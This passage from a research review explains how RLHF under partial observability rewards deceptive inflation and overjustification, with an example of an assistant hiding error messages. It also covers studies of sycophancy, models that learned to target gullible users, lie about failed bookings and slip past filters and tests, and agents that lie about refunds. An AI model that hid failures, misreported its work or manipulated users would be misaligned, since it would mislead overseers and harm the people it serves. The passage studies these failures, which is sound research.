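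$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

which is how good the outcome looks. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, when people want the one with the highest average $G$, written $J$. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

A rater can overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. Let $E^+$ be the average overestimate under a policy and $E^-$ the average underestimate, counting zero for outcomes where that error doesn't occur. Lang and colleagues use these to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

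- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference ($J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher), and raters overestimate it more ($E^+$ is higher).
- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than the reference ($J$ is lower), and raters underestimate it less ($E^-$ is lower).

The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but the student gets no guidance.

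The main theorem concerns a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly best. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem requires that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

$$E^+ - E^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

Both sides of the equation measure how much better the policy looks than it is, on average. The policy that training selects has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, so $E^+$ must be higher or $E^-$ lower. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this as a minimum size for the error. If the selected policy is 3 points worse than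 the best one, raters' errors must favour it by at least 3 points more than they favour the best one.

Deceptive inflation is deception in Park and colleagues' broad sense. It doesn't necessarily meet Ward and colleagues' test, because its definition is a comparison of averages and doesn't specify why the model behaves as it does.

### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers and can now stop, try to install CUDA with error messages showing, or try to install it with them hidden. The rater sees only the log. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping.

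Counting from when the drivers are installed, success is worth 10 points, stopping 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure $-5-r$, where $r$ is how much the person minds the concealment. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater suspects with probability $q$ that the assistant has hidden a failure.

A visible failure costs the assistant 5 points. A silent log looks like a loss of $q(5+r)$, because the rater thinks there may have been no failure at all. Hiding errors therefore pays as long as

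$$q\,(5+r) < 5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

Hiding errors stops benefiting the assistant when the rater's suspicion passes 83% if $r = 1$, or 50% if $r = 5$. If the rater doesn't mind concealment in itself ($r = 0$), the assistant has no reason to show its errors, even when the rater is certain it is hiding them. In simulations, the trained assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicts.

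The table gives average values for $r = 1$:

| Chance of success | Assistant's plan | True value | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 0 | −3.0 | −5.4 |
| 50% | Install, show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 0 | −3.0 | −5.4 |
| 10% | Install, show errors | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
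| 10% | Install, hide errors | −4.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |

When the installation works half the time, a rater with 50% suspicion trains the assistant to hide errors, and a rater with 90% suspicion trains it to show them, which is the best plan. The rater's suspicion matters because the assistant's reward depends on what the rater thinks happened. In Emmons and colleagues' similar example, the reward depended on what the installation was worth to the person, so the assistant turned the error log on without the person needing to be suspicious.

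A rater's suspicion of 50% may be accurate at the time of rating, if half of the silent logs the rater compared came from assistants that stopped and half from assistants that hid a failure. Training then produces an assistant that always hides its failures. Every silent log now conceals one, but the reward model still scores silent logs by the old 50% suspicion. The reward model resembles the opponent in the betting game who folds half the time however often the planner bluffs. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if raters knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ would then equal $J$. Collecting new comparisons would not achieve this unless the raters had found out about the hidden failures.

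Measurements on language models are consistent with this, though they don't isolate the mechanism. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often a model made deceptive positive claims before and after RLHF. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative.

### When raters are too suspicious

More suspicion isn't always better. When the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop. But a rater with 90% suspicion would take its silence for a hidden failure, so training favours an assistant that attempts the installation and shows the error. Losing 3.5 points on average to prove that it isn't hiding anything is called overjustification.

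No level of suspicion in the human evaluator would produce the right behaviour here. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while installing with errors hidden leaves the same log when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds, so on average it looks better than stopping.

In another example, suspicion can make an assistant needlessly verbose. The assistant has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so if it prints nothing, either the installation succeeded or the assistant never tried. A verbose setting prints a long confirmation, which the person would rather not see. Success is worth 5 points, or 4 with the verbose output, and failure is worth −1. Installation succeeds half the time.

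| Assistant's plan | True value | How it looks if the rater trusts silence 10% | How it looks if the rater trusts silence 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

"Trust" is the probability the rater assigns to success when the log is silent. Below 30%, training produces the verbose assistant. Above 30%, it produces one that does nothing and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Installing quietly is the best plan, but it never looks best to the rater because doing nothing leaves the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

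### Telling the learner what raters can see

If developers know what raters see and what they conclude from it, they can include the raters' beliefs in the comparison formula. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater. They computed the probability that the rater would choose each outcome in 28 pairs, fitted one reward model with the standard formula and another with the rater's beliefs included, and then calculated the best policy for each model.

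| Task | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the rater's belief | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Installs, shows errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

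The better-informed learner found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. The problems were tiny and the researchers specified the rater's beliefs, so the test shows only that the idea can work. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second case to luck, because the comparisons did not determine the true reward.

The CUDA comparisons leave the reward undetermined because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Suppose raters who see a success think it equally likely that errors were hidden or showing. Their choices then reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. The true values are 10 and 10, but 5 for an open success and 15 for a concealed one would produce the same choices, so more comparisons would not help. A learner that inferred 5 and 15 would train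 the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

The NumPy comparisons don't have this problem. The learner can infer from other logs that stopping is worth 0. If a rater who trusts silence 90% of the time values a silent log at 4.5 points, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct human model, a learner can't detect a change in the values of outcomes if, for everything the rater might see, the change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. When no such change is possible (apart from adding a constant), small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the reward. Otherwise, some rewards that fit the comparisons can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

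Raters can't always solve the problem by answering more cleverly, either. In another of the paper's examples, two actions usually look identical, but the better one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. Training never selects the better action, whichever appearance the raters favour, because another action produces that appearance more reliably.

For most real tasks, researchers can't write down a rater's beliefs about everything an assistant might have done. Li and colleagues raise this objection to the whole approach, because beliefs specified by hand for one task don't transfer to open-ended ones. Lang and Forré try to make the requirement easier to meet. They assume that people judge outcomes by a limited set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and that a rater believes each feature is present to some degree. If the learner knows the rater believed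 the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute the approval to grasping instead of to hovering in front of the camera.

The learner doesn't need the rater's exact list of features. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows, and if the comparisons leave no ambiguity within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead gives the model a description of the evaluator along with the task during training, so that it can learn which habits please that evaluator in particular. In use, the model receives a description of an ideal evaluator.

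### Raters who see everything but miss something

A rater may have all the evidence on the screen and still not notice what matters. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from comparisons that are hard because the difference is difficult to spot. Raters split about evenly in both cases, so the standard formula gives the answers nearly equal scores. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error can therefore score almost as well as a correct one.

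Uneven attention can reverse a ranking that raters get right. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They pick B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right in every comparison. But if the developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the formula's best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, with C at 0. B's clear win over C raises its score so much that a model trained on these scores would favour B, although most raters prefer A when comparing the two directly.

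Collecting more choices doesn't fix this, because choices reveal only the difference in value multiplied by the attention paid to it. Other measurements, such as response time, might help. In a dataset where 25 people judged the angles of bars, Xing found that a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, whereas response time revealed a little. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Rating chatbot answers is a very different task, so this only hints at what annotation companies could learn by recording how long raters take.

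Xing also examined 15,001 votes comparing pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. If the standard formula were right, a single score for each model would explain all the win rates, apart from chance variation. The win rates were inconsistent with any such scores (p = 0.008), though the mismatch was small. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could pooling votes from different people on different questions.

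The formula also assumes that raters have stable preferences to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy measure, so developers who relied on that measure might not notice the damage.

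A rater who sees and understands a whole conversation may still misjudge how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from the one Lang and colleagues study, because the rater lacks information about the future, which no log could have contained.

### Learning to predict the rater

An AI system trained with RLHF doesn't need a model of people, but it may acquire one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions for an evaluator who rewards answers they believe are true. If the evaluator makes mistakes with a learnable pattern, the highest-scoring strategy is to predict what the evaluator will believe and say that. They prove that any system able to perform optimally under every change in its environment will do this instead of reporting its own beliefs.

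The risk remains even if the training labels contain no mistakes. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using only examples they can label without error. A system that reports what it believes about the code and a system that predicts what the engineers would say both score perfectly in training. They differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineers to find, where the second system calls the code correct even if it has found the bug. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no other basis for favouring one capable system over another may produce either. The proof doesn't give the probability of each, and a method that examined the system's internals as well as its answers might tell them apart.

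## Does a wrong human model explain sycophancy in language models?

A wrong human model partly explains sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. RLHF will encourage sycophancy if raters approve of agreement for its own sake, because its standard formula allows for random errors by raters but not for a consistent bias. Several experiments support this explanation. But researchers who measured open models at each stage of training found them sycophantic before any training on people's preferences, so biased approval can't be the only cause.

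### What raters and reward models preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's rater data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

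They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

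The 95% figure is probably partly due to the shortness of the bare corrections. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The human raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their errors may reflect ignorance more than a preference for agreement. Lang and colleagues' theory of partially informed raters covers that kind of error.

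Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, and others fell when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation increases agreement. Suppose a user states a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree ($y_1$) and those that correct the user ($y_0$). The bias in the comparison data is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

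$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

With unlimited comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, $B$ equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Light optimisation then makes the model agree more if $B$ is positive and less if it is negative. Under heavier optimisation, the change in agreement depends on the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ in each group of answers, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving away from the base model. The highest-scoring answers dominate that average.

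Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. In one case, raters prefer any agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, so $B$ is 0.41. In a second case, they prefer most agreeing answers to a correction 30% of the time, but one agreeing answer in twenty is so convincing that they prefer it 95% of the time. Raters in the second case prefer the correction in about two-thirds of comparisons, and $B$ is −0.66.

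| Penalty λ | Agreement if raters slightly favour it | Agreement if raters usually reject it but a few answers are very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 82% |

In the second case, light training reduces sycophancy and heavy training greatly increases it, even though the raters' choices are the same in both. So a model can become sycophantic even when it is trained on a dataset in which raters usually prefer the truth.

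Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behaviour. For each question on which a user pushed a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that biased rewards change behaviour in the predicted direction. The researchers did not collect new human comparisons, so their only support for the link from raters to rewards is their proofs.

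Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$c = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\lambda) \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\lambda) \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty keeps agreement from rising above the base model's rate while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the first case above, the penalty is 0.41 for every λ. In the second, it is 1.45 at λ = 0.5 and brings agreement back from 82% to 20%. But it doesn't control how persuasive the agreeing answers are, and 99% of those that remain are the very convincing kind, compared with 5% before training. The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and they have not tried it in training.

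### More convincing, but no more correct

Other qualities can win approval without improving an answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained models on two tasks and had people judge their outputs before and after the training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements.

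| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They still used the full three minutes, as they had before training, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators hadn't stopped trying. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less. This strongly suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

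On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, they wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% but had a mistake that was easier to spot.

For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests instead of using human ratings. They based this on a pilot study in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The experiment therefore shows the effect of optimising a reward that has a known human weakness built in. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so these error rates may not apply to today's much stronger systems.

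### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weighting could be enough to make the combined reward favour agreement. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the user 1 point higher than agreeing, while users' ratings score agreeing 2 points higher. If users' ratings get 30% of the weight, the combined reward still favours correcting by 0.1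 points, but at 40% it favours agreeing by 0.2 points.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like the model. A trial that measures approval can't show whether a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way.

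OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

### When people prefer the worse assistant

Experiments suggest why relying on users' ratings is risky. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI sycophancy, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. Eleven models were 49 percentage points more likely than human advisers to tell users that they had acted rightly. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or reconcile. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were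 more willing to use it again.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed the conversation more when the chatbot agreed with them, but felt they had learned more when it challenged them. A popular chatbot with its default settings had much the same effect as the agreeing one.

The preference looks weaker in the data developers use for training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's rater data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and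 agreement was appropriate.

People may want agreement most when the question is about themselves. For users' mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because a rater who shares the misconception will like seeing it confirmed. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of people rating answers to their own prompts.

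Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general human taste for agreement is too simple an explanation for sycophancy. But they did not train models on these comparisons, and the example with a few very convincing answers shows that the average preference is not enough to predict the effect of heavy optimisation. Sycophancy could also arise without any bias in the raters, if the reward model learns from many cases of appropriate agreement and wrongly generalises that agreement is good.

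### Sycophancy before preference training

The most direct challenge comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models at every major stage of training. A base model first learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training comes after that. Averaged over the three models, the sycophancy scores were:

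| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or shields the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points, and the fine-tuned models had already reached at least 92% of their later scores. The 92% figure is slightly too high because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Counting only the score above 50%, one model, Tülu 3, had reached 83% of its later level.

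The largest increase late in training was in one model, whose score on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points during a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. That increase did not come from human approval either.

Biased approval could still have entered indirectly, because other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and their developers had already trained them on human preferences. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, since the developers have not published full details of how they trained those models. All three tested models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

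### Imitation and uncertainty

Some apparent sycophancy may come from imitating human text, in which people often defer to those who seem to know. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They added a claim to the prompt, such as a professor or an unreliable stranger naming an answer, and measured how much it changed the model's probabilities. Base models already gave the professor more weight than the unreliable stranger, and later training mostly preserved the ranking of sources. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so part of what looks like deference is the model repeating a letter it has just read.

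A model may also change its answer because it is unsure, which can be reasonable. Suppose it thinks answer A is 60% likely and B 40%, and users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time. If a user suggests B, the probability of A falls to 27%, so the model should switch. If it had started 99% sure of A, the probability would fall only to 96%, and it should keep its answer.

Yao and colleagues separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model already held its answer. They measure firmness as the gap in log-probability between the model's own answer and the one the user suggests. The model adopts the suggestion only if the claim closes that gap. Later training made the gap about two to twenty times larger, so a model can change its answer less often without giving the user's claim any less weight.

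The models behaved differently in conversation. When a user objected without giving a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept a correct answer. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the base models did, even among answers held equally firmly. If the user replied with a specific wrong answer, these versions adopted it on 61–100% of questions they had got right. In several model families, they gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their weakest ones. Uncertainty can't explain that pattern, which Yao and colleagues call compliance. However, Qwen2.5 Instruct kept most of its firmest answers, so further training doesn't have to produce this pattern.

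Preference training also affected this behavior differently across model families. In Tülu 3, the tendency to give in to a bare objection was strongest after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 the tendency grew at every stage.

### Instructions to be agreeable

Developers increasingly let an AI judge score answers using written criteria, so badly worded criteria can reward sycophancy even when no rater is biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The researchers did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalised answers that challenged them.

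They then trained one small model with each set of criteria and another with criteria that favoured the opposite value. The first group agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions and the second on 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, but the difference was small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

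Current products vary far more than that. On questions designed to invite undue agreement, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced several of them. Training on preferences is standard practice, so this range suggests the details of training matter more than whether developers use human feedback at all.

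### Habit or plan?

RLHF doesn't require a model to predict anyone's reaction, so sycophancy may be only learned exploitation, meaning a habit that raters happened to reward. Planned manipulation would require the model to predict how a person will respond and choose its answer to produce that response.

Training in Wen and colleagues' experiment rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and a program that passes two such tests will often pass others like them. A habit of writing programs that pass simple tests is therefore enough to explain why the programs passed tests that the evaluators had not yet written, even though this can look planned.

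Ward and colleagues test for intent by asking what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. A similar test might show whether a model misleads people to win approval or out of habit. Researchers could tell the model that the evaluator will approve whatever it writes. A model that misleads people to win approval would no longer have a reason to, while one acting out of habit would probably continue. The test would work only if the model believed the statement, and a model might also have learned different habits for different kinds of evaluator.

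Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in language models, and strengthening it in one model raised its sycophancy score from 23 to about 50 out of 100. This shows that the model represents something like agreement, but not that it predicts how the reader will react. Evidence of planning would be stronger if researchers found an internal prediction of what the reader will believe and showed that altering it changes the answer.

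Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. One would expect this if their model did not register that it was misleading anyone, but the detector may also have been measuring the wrong thing.

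## Do language models adjust their honesty to the person they face?

A language model can learn to mislead some people and be honest with others if its training rewards this and something in the conversation reveals which kind of person it faces. But models don't always use what they know about the other party. In experiments from 2026, whether the other party was trusting, knowledgeable or even real often made little difference to how a model behaved. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users or AI agents dealing with each other, and very little from real people.

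### Training on users' ratings

The sycophancy experiments described so far mostly measured how a model treats users in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied models that learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of different kinds of users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater judging its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, so a model that learns from their ratings can adapt to each of them.

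The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by other language models. Training then made replies that earned a thumbs up more likely and replies that earned a thumbs down less likely. The researchers repeated this until users' approval stopped rising, in four settings:

| Setting | What simulated users reward | What the model learned |
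|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they want to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

When every simulated user gave such ratings, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

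The booking assistant could lie because users did not see the failed attempt, much as the raters in Lang and colleagues' theory could not see hidden error messages. Nothing similar was hidden from the users in the therapy setting, who approved of the encouragement because they wanted it.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who bring a serious problem to a chatbot would probably not reward it for making the problem worse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. Some had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others had backgrounds implying that they were independent, and they rewarded sound advice.

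Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest appropriately. In a test with two users who differed only in the character traits that made one of them gullible, the model encouraged the gullible user's harmful behaviour and gave the other sensible advice.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small group matters. Suppose gullible users approve only of encouragement and independent users approve only of sound advice. If 2% of users are gullible, a model that gives everyone sound advice wins approval 98% of the time, and a model that encourages everyone wins approval 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each group what it approves of and win approval every time. The gain from targeting shrinks as fewer users are gullible, but there is some gain as long as any are.

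Gullible users are harder to tell apart from independent ones when they make up a smaller share of users. Encouragement works better for the model than sound advice only if the user is more likely than not to be gullible. With 49 independent users for every gullible one, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gullible users to justify encouragement. A cue found in 90% of gullible users and 1% of independent ones is good enough, but if 2% of independent users show it, the model does better to give sound advice. A model that distinguishes between them more accurately can therefore benefit from targeting smaller groups.

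The simulated backgrounds probably made the two groups easier to distinguish than they would be in real conversations. However, the model still targeted the gullible users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible. The experiment had no real users, so it can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement. It does show that a developer who trains on users' ratings can't assume the majority's ratings will outweigh those of a small minority.

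As with sycophancy, this behaviour could be a learned habit rather than a plan. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by letting a trained model reason privately before it replied. The model almost always justified its encouragement as good for the user, and quite often it said it was willing to manipulate or deceive users for the users' own good. The training had not included any private reasoning, so the model may have been making excuses for a habit it had already learned, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.

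Training on a mixed population of users can lead a model to target some of them, but a biased minority can also make the model slightly less honest towards everyone. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, a 2025 paper on training with biased users, a model's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5% after fine-tuning on conversations in which 10% of the simulated users were biased.

### Why sycophancy tests missed it

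Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original model.

The test questions did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Even a test that used the right kind of conversation could easily miss this behaviour if it reported only an average. If testers sampled 1,000 users from the same population, about 20 would be gullible, and a model that encouraged all 20 would still behave well 98% of the time.

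Targeting can't be the whole explanation, because scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had been gullible. Another likely reason is that the tests measure different behaviour from what the models learned in training. A model that keeps a correct factual answer when a user challenges it may still encourage someone to take drugs. The unchanged scores surprised the researchers, who had found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their settings often carried over to others.

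A language model also judged the trained models' replies directly. It recognised the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings but often missed the subtler ones in the other two settings. Only the developer could run such a check, because it requires conversations like those used in training.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapy model, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the safety examples had worked.

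They also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to remove conversations in which the trained model had behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter didn't flag this as harmful, and users would find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

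In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained, where users rewarded the replies closest to what they wanted.

### Customers who trust and customers who check

A model without this kind of training may not adjust its lies to the person at all. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents for companies that preferred not to give customers what they were owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question to make sure it knew what the customer was owed.

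The customers were simulated and began with high, medium or low trust in the agent. Trusting customers tended to accept its explanations, while distrustful ones were more likely to look up the policy. The agents had an incentive to deny the refund but no instruction to lie, and they were not told how much the customer trusted them.

The agents lied roughly 24–25% of the time at all three levels of trust, though trust affected how often the lies worked and how often customers caught them. A planner with an accurate model of each customer would have lied only to the ones who wouldn't check.

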